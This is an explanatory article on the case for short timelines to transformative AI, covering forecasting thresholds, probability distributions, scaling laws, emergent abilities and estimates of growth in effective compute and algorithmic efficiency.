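# Arguments for short timelines to transformative AI

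## What "transformative AI" and "short timelines" mean

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In AI forecasting, a "timeline" is an estimate of when TAI, or some other stated milestone, will arrive. A "short" timeline puts the arrival within about ten years. *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, a report from Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, uses 2035 as the cutoff. The case for short timelines rests mainly on trends that have already run for several years in the computing power used for training, the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish, and the amount customers spend on those systems. Sceptics dispute how long these trends can last and whether the resulting systems would be transformative.

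"Short timelines" now refers to a shorter period than it once did. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, repeats an observation by the policy researcher Helen Toner that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, short timelines meant something like ten to twenty years, and long ones meant no sign of human-level AI for the next thirty. Many people who defend long timelines today expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years.

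### The thresholds

TAI is defined by its effects. Ord's rough thresholds are that AI could take over from humanity if its goals clashed with ours, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He prefers thresholds like these because most plans need to produce results before the world changes that much. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans, although the careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses "better than humans" in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*. AI could meet one definition without the other, since an AGI might change little for years while firms, regulators and power grids catch up, and a system well short of AGI might change a great deal if it did scientific research well.

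Neither term has a precise boundary. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for it, but they won't be able to say exactly when they enter it. He thinks we have already reached the cloud's edge, since a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that current frontier systems count as AGI. He would set the bar a bit higher, but grants that this is debatable.

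Forecasters who want a date they can check therefore use narrower thresholds. The most widely used set comes from the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast by the AI Futures Project, the small group that also published the scenario *AI 2027*. The group uses "AGI" only as a loose name for the whole set.

The automated coder is the earliest threshold in the set. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools. The working test is a thought experiment in which the system replaces every human coder at a present-day AI company and can use 5% of the company's computing power. The system passes if the work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

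A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) must also have research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

A higher threshold is top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system meets this threshold if, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do all these jobs at once, since there might not be enough chips to run that many copies.

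All of these tests concern what a system could do if it were introduced into today's world, and they leave out the years that deployment may take. The automated coder and the SAR concern only work inside an AI company, so either could arrive without any visible effect on the economy. Forecasters care about them because they might speed up later AI progress.

The choice of threshold can change a forecast by decades. When Grace and colleagues polled AI academics in 2023, the median year was 2047 for machines that do better than people, without help, at every possible task, and 2116, 69 years later, for "all human occupations becoming fully automatable". But jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, and much of the gap must come from the wording rather than beliefs about technology. The AI Futures Project, which cites the two dates,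 points to other large framing effects in the same survey and doubts that most respondents had thought much about the question. Among people who have, the dates for different thresholds are closer together. 80,000 Hours reports that the AI Futures forecasters expected expert-level AI one to three years after the automated coder.

Some disagreements about timelines arise because people have different events in mind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including the first system with a given ability, the first large impact on the physical world, and the "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

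### A timeline is a probability distribution

Researchers express a timeline as a set of probabilities rather than a single date, with one probability for each future year that transformative AI arrives in that year. The mode is the year with the highest probability. The median is the year when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. People often quote an 80% interval, which runs from the year when the cumulative probability reaches 10% to the year when it reaches 90%.

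The mode and median coincide in a symmetrical distribution, but AI timelines are lopsided. Transformative AI has not happened yet, so a forecast of its arrival cannot extend into the past, but it can extend indefinitely into the future. The AI Futures Project adds, in a reply to a reader, that growth in computing power and the research workforce is projected to slow over time, which spreads the remaining probability over many years.

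A probability curve by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, shows the effect. The curve, which Ord reproduces in *Broad Timelines*, is for the arrival of TED-AI. It peaks in 2028, but the cumulative probability by then is only 27%, so Kokotajlo gave nearly a three-in-four chance that TED-AI would arrive after the most likely year. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to sometime after 2050. In November 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their forecasts to earlier dates, so the years in this curve are out of date, but its shape is typical.

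Confusing the mode with the median has caused misunderstandings. *AI 2027* set its scenario in that year because it was Kokotajlo's modal year, but his median had already moved to 2028 by publication, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time. When the group released a new model some months later, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's output and reported a long delay. AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that this mixed up two statistics. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had in fact slipped from 2028 to the end of 2030. The newspapers were also using a third number, the date a model gives when every parameter is set to its median value, which can differ noticeably from the median of many simulated runs.

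With a lopsided distribution, two people who seem to disagree can also both be right. One may stress that the world could change within a few years, while the other replies that ten to twenty years is more likely than two or three. Ord observes that both statements are true of his own distribution.

### The condition that nobody slows down

Many forecasts depend on a condition that headlines leave out. 80,000 Hours gives its probabilities "absent a major pause", and the November 2026 forecasts of Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Until August 2026, the AI Futures group was unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical delays. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of its forecasters explicitly assumed no such delays. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group chose to forecast what happens if development goes as fast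 as is technically feasible, because it thought this was more informative than guessing the odds of various degrees of slowdown.

This is a reasonable way to keep an engineering question apart from a political one, but it means that the published number is not the probability that the thing happens. If *S* stands for a deliberate slowdown and *T* for the year of arrival, the plain probability is

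P(T ≤ t) = P(no S) × P(T ≤ t | no S) + P(S) × P(T ≤ t | S).

If a forecaster puts the chance of transformative AI by some year at 50% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and thinks a slowdown has a one-in-three chance, the overall probability is 40%. Forecasters also set different conditions. A forecast "absent a major pause" presumably still has to allow for a recession or a war over Taiwan, both of which 80,000 Hours lists as things that could delay AGI, while a forecast that assumes the fastest feasible progress arguably leaves them out.

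### How a language model is made and run

Most of the trends concern large language models. Developers start with pretraining, in which a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, predicts what comes next in a text. The training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters to make a better prediction more likely, repeating this over trillions of pieces of text. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. Human raters mark which outputs are useful, or a program checks answers to mathematics or coding problems, and further training makes outputs like the successful ones more common. Heavy training on checkable problems produces a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. After training, users can still get better answers by using more computation on each question, known as test-time compute,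 for instance by letting the chain run longer or by collecting a hundred attempts and taking the most common answer. Finally, engineers add scaffolding, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop. The model then works as an agent, proposing actions that the software carries out and receiving the results until the task is finished or has failed.

Developers can improve each of these stages by using more compute, meaning more calculations, or by finding algorithms that need fewer calculations for the same result. Forecasters multiply the two gains and call the product effective compute.

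### The common form of the arguments

Nearly all the arguments for short timelines have three premises.

1. Measured growth: some input to AI (compute, money, researchers) or output (test scores, length of tasks, revenue) has grown at a known rate.
2. Continuation: the growth will go on for some stated number of years.
3. Sufficiency: the level it reaches by then is enough for transformation, or for a threshold that leads there.

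Sufficiency looks like the weakest of these, because hardly anyone can say what level is enough. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the longest task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. Kokotajlo, writing with the AI Futures Project, wondered whether an automated coder would need a horizon of one month at 80% success or one of a hundred years. Under exponential growth, even that disagreement changes the date by only a few years. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, raising the required level from *L*₁ to *L*₂ delays the date by *d* × log₂(*L*₂/*L*₁) months. A hundred years is 1,200 times one month, or a little over ten doublings. Those take about three and a half years at the four-month doubling time that 80,000 Hours reports for recent models, and six years at the earlier pace of seven months.

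But the trend has to continue for all of those extra years. As a rule of thumb, the AI Futures group expects a trend to last about as long as it has lasted so far, and 80,000 Hours expects growth in compute and in the research workforce to slow around 2028 to 2032. If AI does not reach the required time horizon before growth slows, each further doubling will take longer and the delay will grow. Lifland and colleagues also concede that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, which is one reason they began to extrapolate revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers as well.

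The evidence for measured growth includes counts of effective compute, METR's time horizons, revenue, and AI companies' reports of how much of their own research AI does. The evidence for continuation, the premise that this growth will go on, includes the steady gains from larger training runs, the supply of money, chips and researchers, the rise of reinforcement learning just as many people thought pretraining was running out, and the poor record of earlier predictions that progress would stop. Expert-level results in mathematics and science support sufficiency, the premise that continued growth would be enough to produce transformative AI. Another argument for sufficiency is that AI only has to automate AI research, since that research would then supply whatever was missing. The sceptics' strongest arguments are also about sufficiency, because a trend on well-defined tasks can run for years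 without showing that a system can learn on the job, work reliably or handle open-ended projects.

Convergence Analysis instead groups the arguments by what drives progress. One driver is compute scaling. In its account, this argument assumes that compute will remain the main limit on language models until TAI, and that compute will grow fast enough to allow a training run of the necessary size by 2035. Critics can dispute the first assumption by pointing to another bottleneck, such as data or algorithms, and the second by arguing that investment or electricity will run short or that the necessary run is too large.

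The other driver is recursive improvement, any feedback loop that repeatedly improves the ability to improve AI. Convergence Analysis calls the loop direct when AI systems do the research themselves, and indirect when it passes through society, as when AI earns money that pays for more chips. A direct loop would change two of the premises, because growth might speed up instead of merely continuing, and the level that counts as sufficient would drop to whatever AI research requires. Whether the loop leads to TAI by 2035 depends on how soon it starts, how far away TAI is at that point, how fast the loop runs and how long it can continue. Critics expect each step to be harder than the last as researchers use up the easy discoveries. Convergence Analysis replies that the loop need not accelerate forever, or at all, to reach TAI by then.

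The report describes seven routes to TAI by 2035, five of which combine the two drivers, and treats the number of routes as a reason for more confidence. This is only partly right, because the routes are not independent. In two of the five, compute scaling stalls and direct recursive improvement takes over, which requires AI to be good enough at research by the time of the stall. Compute scaling is the most likely way for it to have reached that level.

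## Steady returns from larger training runs

The compute-scaling argument assumes that a larger training run reliably produces a better model. The main evidence comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They relate the resources used in pretraining to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The model assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability before seeing it, and the loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. A token given a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one given 10% has a loss of 2.3. The model's loss is the average over all tokens.

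### The formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell along a smooth power law as they increased the parameters, data or compute, so long as neither of the other two limited the model. When compute was allocated optimally, the loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. This relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Design details such as the network's ratio of depth to width made little difference.

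Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on a bigger model. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this was the wrong split. They trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

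L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining;
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens;
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word in real text is never fully determined;
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model of limited size;
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of data.

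The constants A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. The published fit was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with ten times the compute can raise N and D by a factor of √10 each, or about 3.2. The model-size penalty then falls to 68% of its old value and the data penalty to 72%, so the reducible loss, which is everything above E, falls by about 30%.

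The main practical result was the even split, which Hoffmann and colleagues tested by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. Kaplan's group was wrong partly because it used the same training schedule for every model, which made short training runs look worse than they were.

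The published constants were also slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and could not reproduce the fit. The fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original lead authors later confirmed, and rounding the exponents had made the error worse. The corrected exponents are 0.348 for model size and 0.366 for data, which raises the 30% in the example to about a third. The correction strengthened the practical advice. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used. A later retest, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), also confirmed the advice.

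### What each step costs

The reducible loss is a small part of the total loss. With the corrected constants, a model of Chinchilla's size and data has a reducible loss of about 0.157 and an irreducible loss of 1.817. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third, to 0.104, which lowers the total loss by less than 3%. Halving the original 0.157 takes about fifty times the compute, and a hundred times the compute brings it down to 0.069.

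Each step therefore takes ten times as much compute as the last and removes a third of whatever is left. 80,000 Hours describes the pattern as a linear decline in loss for exponentially more compute, which slightly overstates the returns because each step reduces loss by less than the one before. The date implied by a scaling argument depends heavily on how fast money and chips become available. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold step takes about twenty months. If it grows by half each year, the same step takes nearly six years.

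The formulas are also just curves that fit past results, so they don't guarantee that the trend will continue. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the improvement must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. Until recently, no theory could predict the exponents for a modern language model. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) presents the first that does. The theory covers the case in which data is the limit, and it uses two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context helps in predicting the next token. Its predictions matched training runs on two small datasets. If it holds up at larger scale, it will be a better basis for extrapolating than a long run of good fits, though it would still predict only loss.

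### From loss to ability

The case for short timelines also requires that lower loss, meaning better prediction, leads to greater ability. Intuitively, predicting some texts well requires the skill used to produce them. For example, a model that reliably predicts the last line of a worked sum has probably learned to do the sum.

There is good evidence that models solve more problems as their loss falls. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, trained a family of OpenAI models called Codex on public Python code. They tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 new programming problems they had written, and used unit tests to check whether each answer worked. The loss on unseen code followed a power law in model size, as it had for ordinary text. With one attempt per problem, the share of problems solved rose smoothly from 13.2% for a model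 with 300 million parameters to 28.8% for one with 12 billion.

But the same experiment shows that performance also depends heavily on things other than size. GPT-3 solved none of the problems, although its largest version has over ten times as many parameters as the best Codex model. GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters whose training text was 8% code, did about as well as a Codex model thirty times smaller. A scaling law describes what happens when a developer adds compute to a fixed training recipe, and changing the recipe can improve performance more than several increases in compute.

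OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was a harder test because the company made its predictions before training finished. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), staff fitted a power law to models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, they used this fit to predict the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data, and the prediction was accurate. They also used models trained with at least 1,000 times less compute to predict how many HumanEval problems GPT-4 would solve. Most of these predictions were close, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems.

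This is probably the best single piece of evidence that ability can be forecast from scale. However, the method only works on problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, since a pass rate of zero gives nothing to extrapolate. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest HumanEval problems for this reason. Forecasts of transformative AI are mainly about tasks that no current model can do, which this method excludes. The predictions OpenAI described also did not cover the exam results that attracted the most attention, such as GPT-4's rise from the bottom 10% to the top 10% on a simulated bar exam.

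80,000 Hours suggests relating training compute directly to benchmark scores instead of loss. Scores have risen steadily with each tenfold increase in compute. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of questions chosen because language models struggled with them, they climbed as training compute grew a thousandfold. This approach avoids the awkward step of inferring ability from loss. But a benchmark score is weak evidence of abilities the benchmark doesn't test, so it remains unclear whether larger training runs would be sufficient for transformative AI.

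### Where loss and ability come apart

A lower average loss does not improve every skill. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher across all the collections in a large test set, but it did worse on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, report more generally that as models grow, some tasks improve steadily, others level off and a few get worse. They trained a neural network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks from each task's own history and the loss. Its average error was 1.99%, against 3.56% for the usual S-shaped formula. So ability may be fairly predictable in the short run, but the loss curve alone is a poor predictor of performance on any particular task.

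A lower loss may not change a model's answers. In *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that loss depends on the probability of the correct token, not on how that token ranks against the wrong ones. Suppose a model raises the correct token from 20% to 30%, which lowers its loss considerably. If the model always picks its most probable token, its answer changes from wrong to right when the most likely wrong token is at 25%, but stays wrong when that token is at 35%.

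Small improvements in loss can produce sudden changes in what a model gets right, though researchers have long disagreed about how sudden these changes are. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models. If they are right, a given ability could appear at almost any date even if loss falls smoothly.

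Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. If an addition test has ten-digit answers and gives credit only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 0.1%. At 70% per digit it scores 3%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. The skill improves gradually, but a chart of the scores stays flat for a long stretch and then rises sharply. Quanta Magazine reported that the three researchers found this kind of gradual improvement when they scored addition by how much of the answer was correct.

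This explains some jumps well, but it is perhaps less reassuring than it sounds, because users usually need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong line may not run, so a customer waiting for a working program will see a sudden jump even if a smoother measure shows gradual progress. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that all-or-nothing tests were illegitimate. They argued that a researcher who also tracked a smoother measure could have seen the change coming.

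Some jumps remain under smoother measures, too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes tests on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese set of exams, with two continuous measures in place of plain accuracy: the probability that a model gives to the correct choice, and the squared error of its probabilities. Performance still stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, then rose sharply. Experiments in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggest that chance plays a part. Training runs on tasks such as adding long numbers fell into two clusters, one that had learned the task and one that had not, with few in between, and the clusters remained under a continuous score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, attributes some but not all of the reported jumps to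 the choice of measure.

Scaling laws are much better at predicting the next model's loss than at predicting which new things it will be able to do. Two forecasters could agree on every point of the loss curve even if one expects research skill to appear after one more tenfold increase in training compute and the other expects it after four. If compute grows fourfold per year, their dates would be about five years apart.

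### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and slower growth in pretraining

Scaling laws have also become harder for outsiders to check since GPT-4. OpenAI withheld that model's size and training compute, citing competition and safety, and its chart of the loss prediction shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Most figures for later models are outside estimates.

Until 2025, each full GPT generation had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, increased compute roughly tenfold. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood reports that Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the team was aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to spread the work over several computing clusters because no single one was big enough. Customers paid 15 times as much per input token as they did for GPT-4o, and 10 times as much per output token.

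By the formula, ten times the compute should give about half a generation of improvement, since ten is half of a hundred on a logarithmic scale, but many people were disappointed by GPT-4.5. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow checked the result against Meta's Llama 3 family, eight text models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta released all eight within eight months, so the differences between them should come mostly from scale and little from better methods. The trend through them predicted how far ahead of GPT-4 a model with ten times its pretraining compute should be, and GPT-4.5 was on the predicted line or a little above it.

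I would not put much weight on this, if only because two years of better algorithms also separate GPT-4 from GPT-4.5.

 

Better algorithms alone should have put GPT-4.5 above a trend line based on compute, so if it only matches the line, it may have gained less from its extra compute than the match suggests.

GPT-5 then broke the pattern. It was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, following the pattern would have taken about 10^27 calculations in pretraining, a million times as many as GPT-2's whole training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to OpenAI concentrating on post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, and applying it to a smaller model. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, with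 GPT-6 probably returning to the old pattern.

This choice had advantages in both price and performance. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. tmychow argues that researchers had found ways to get better performance for far less money in other parts of training. A bigger model also costs more each time someone uses it, while extra post-training can improve a model without making it larger.

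Slower growth in pretraining is therefore weak evidence that the scaling laws have failed, since a company may slow down because it has found a cheaper way to improve its models. The slowdown does count against a simple version of the compute argument, in which developers reach transformative AI just by making the pretraining run larger, because the company with the most experience of that approach chose to use its next increase in compute elsewhere.

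### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview added to the case for larger pretraining runs. 80,000 Hours reports that Mythos was significantly ahead of trend on a composite of many benchmarks, and that the leading explanation is a significantly larger pretraining run. If so, pretraining could still produce large gains after two years in which most attention went to reinforcement learning, and developers could combine the two.

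Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the idea that scaling leads to AGI, thinks Mythos is close to the existing trend. Part of the disagreement is about which years to use as the baseline. Progress has been faster in some periods than in others, so a new model looks further ahead of a trend line fitted to slower years than of one fitted to recent years. If Marcus is right, there is no unusual gain to attribute to a larger training run.

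Even if Mythos was well ahead, better data, better algorithms or more reinforcement learning could have produced its scores. Anthropic has published no compute figure, so the larger training run is an inference. That inference is attractive largely because scaling laws lead people to expect better scores from bigger runs, so Mythos cannot independently confirm those laws. GPT-4.5 is better documented, since OpenAI's own staff described the tenfold aim, and its extra pretraining produced a broadly better model that was too expensive for what it did.

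## Counting growth in effective compute

The best-known attempt to add up the gains from more compute and better algorithms is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He called his method "counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude. An OOM is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold increase is two OOMs and a threefold increase is about half of one. He concluded that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

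### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner uses the jump from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 as his unit of progress. He compares GPT-2, which could string together a few plausible sentences, to a preschooler. He compares GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4, which beat most high-school students on standard exams, to a smart high-schooler. He then sorts the causes of the jump into three groups.

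- **Compute.** Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 4 × 10^21 calculations to train GPT-2, and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 to train GPT-4. The training compute of leading systems had been growing by about half an OOM a year, mostly because companies were spending more on chips.
- **Algorithmic efficiency.** If a better method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute, Aschenbrenner counts it as one OOM of extra effective compute. He puts this growth at half an OOM a year as well, based on image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2021 and a similar estimate for language models.
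- **"Unhobbling".** This is his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step before answering, or using tools. In one METR test, better post-training and scaffolding raised the score of the same GPT-4 base model from 5% to nearly 40%.

He found no good way to put unhobbling on the same scale as the other two, so his totals leave it out.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
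|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | raw text predictor to chatbot | chatbot to agent |

The yearly rates don't quite add up to his best guess. Half an OOM per year from each source gives four OOMs, or 10,000-fold growth, over four years, but he expects 100,000-fold. This is probably because the end of 2027 is nearly five years after GPT-4's release. That would mean he allows more time for the second jump than the first one took.

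Aschenbrenner argues that if five orders of magnitude of effective compute took AI from preschooler to high-schooler, another five should take it to something like a PhD graduate or an expert. Unhobbling should also turn the chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker" that can use a computer and spend weeks on a project. Such a system could do AI research, and he thinks the automated researchers would then solve any remaining problems.

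Aschenbrenner also thinks AGI is more likely to arrive this decade than in later ones. Forecasters don't know how much effective compute AGI needs, so he thinks they should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude (OOMs) instead of years. Suppose someone thinks AGI needs up to 15 more OOMs, and that each is equally likely to be the last one required. At one OOM a year, AGI has about a 7% chance of arriving in any given year. If growth slows to a quarter of an OOM a year, the chance drops below 2%. Aschenbrenner expects such a slowdown in the early 2030s, when spending can no longer multiply, and concedes that AGI might be a long way off if it hasn't arrived by then. He also saw "a very real chance things stall out" earlier because developers were running out of text to train on.

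### The sum behind 2028

80,000 Hours uses the same method with slightly different numbers. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of each calculation every year, so effective compute grows 12-fold a year. GPT-4 had about 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-2. At 12-fold a year, another 300,000-fold rise takes log(300,000) / log(12), or 5.1 years. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, that leads to spring 2028. The training run would then use about 2 × 10^28 calculations, roughly 1,000 times as many as GPT-4's, and cost around $6 billion. Better algorithms would supply the remaining factor of 300.

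The projected date depends little on the estimated size of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's range of 4.5 to 6 OOMs gives dates between spring 2027 and autumn 2028. *Retrospective Book Review* (2025), the AGI Friday newsletter's review of *Situational Awareness*, put the multiplier at only 21,000, which also gives spring 2027.

The assumption about raw compute matters more. 80,000 Hours also writes that companies are building clusters able to train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in 2028, not 1,000 times. With that figure, effective compute would grow 30,000-fold by 2028. Raw compute would have to keep growing fourfold a year for another twenty months to make up the missing factor of ten.

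If effective compute grew at a perfectly steady rate, that rate would not affect how long the next jump takes. GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years, so another four years would produce a jump of the same size, whether the rate was 12-fold or 40-fold. Learning that algorithms have always improved faster than people thought is therefore no reason to expect AGI sooner, because the original jump was bigger than people thought too. The expected date changes only if the growth rate does. 80,000 Hours gets five years instead of four because raw compute grew unusually fast at the start of the earlier period, when OpenAI went from a small experiment with GPT-2 to a whole data centre for GPT-3.

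### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers pick a level of performance and measure how much training compute developers needed to reach it in different years. If a task took 90 units of compute in 2020 and 10 in 2022, efficiency rose ninefold in two years, or threefold a year. In an early estimate of this kind, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, which meant that efficiency had doubled every 16 months.

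The threefold figure usually comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Using over 200 results on two standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly improvements of 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold. They also found that growth in compute contributed more to performance gains over the period than better algorithms did. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this estimate with two others, a threefold estimate from the prices of open models and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

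The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on which level of performance the researcher picks. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on an image-recognition test halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every 0.67 months, or about three weeks. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an early method can reach an easy target with more compute, so better algorithms seem to add little. The same method might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, so nearly all the progress is attributed to better algorithms.

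Some estimates for recent models are much higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models released from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level on a combined benchmark score, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median slope is a 16-fold fall in the compute needed each year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

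These figures measure "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some developer has already reached, whereas the sum needs progress at the frontier. One way to catch up with less compute is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation requires that somebody has already trained the better model, so it helps followers much more than leaders. If the 16-fold and 60-fold rates did apply at the frontier, the next 300,000-fold jump would have finished between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Either the rates don't apply there, or a jump of that size was not enough to produce an automated AI researcher.

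Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates for pretraining that range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess, including post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He offers this tentatively, and notes that one of his own published estimates wrongly assumed that all companies had equally good software at the same time. A critic calculated that correcting this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. Companies also rarely disclose how much compute they used, and they can tune models to do well on benchmarks. Threefold a year is a reasonable figure for pretraining, but the rate for training as a whole is much less certain.

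### Whether compute and algorithms are independent

Multiplying four by three assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if compute grew more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this by comparing the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to match the LSTM in runs of 10^15 calculations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Between those two points, a fourfold increase in compute multiplied the Transformer's measured efficiency advantage by about 1.8 without any new discovery.

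On this analysis, the move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains at 2023 scale, measured in orders of magnitude. Most of the rest came from rebalancing model size and training data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022. Today's developers have already made both changes, so a forecaster can't count them again. To keep up the old rate, researchers would have to find another improvement as large as the Transformer, or steadily improve something else, such as the training data.

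The evidence has a serious weakness, though. The experiments used at most 10^18 calculations, and the paper extrapolates the results to 10^23, about a hundred times less than GPT-4's training. It also leaves out data and post-training. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, since models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little.

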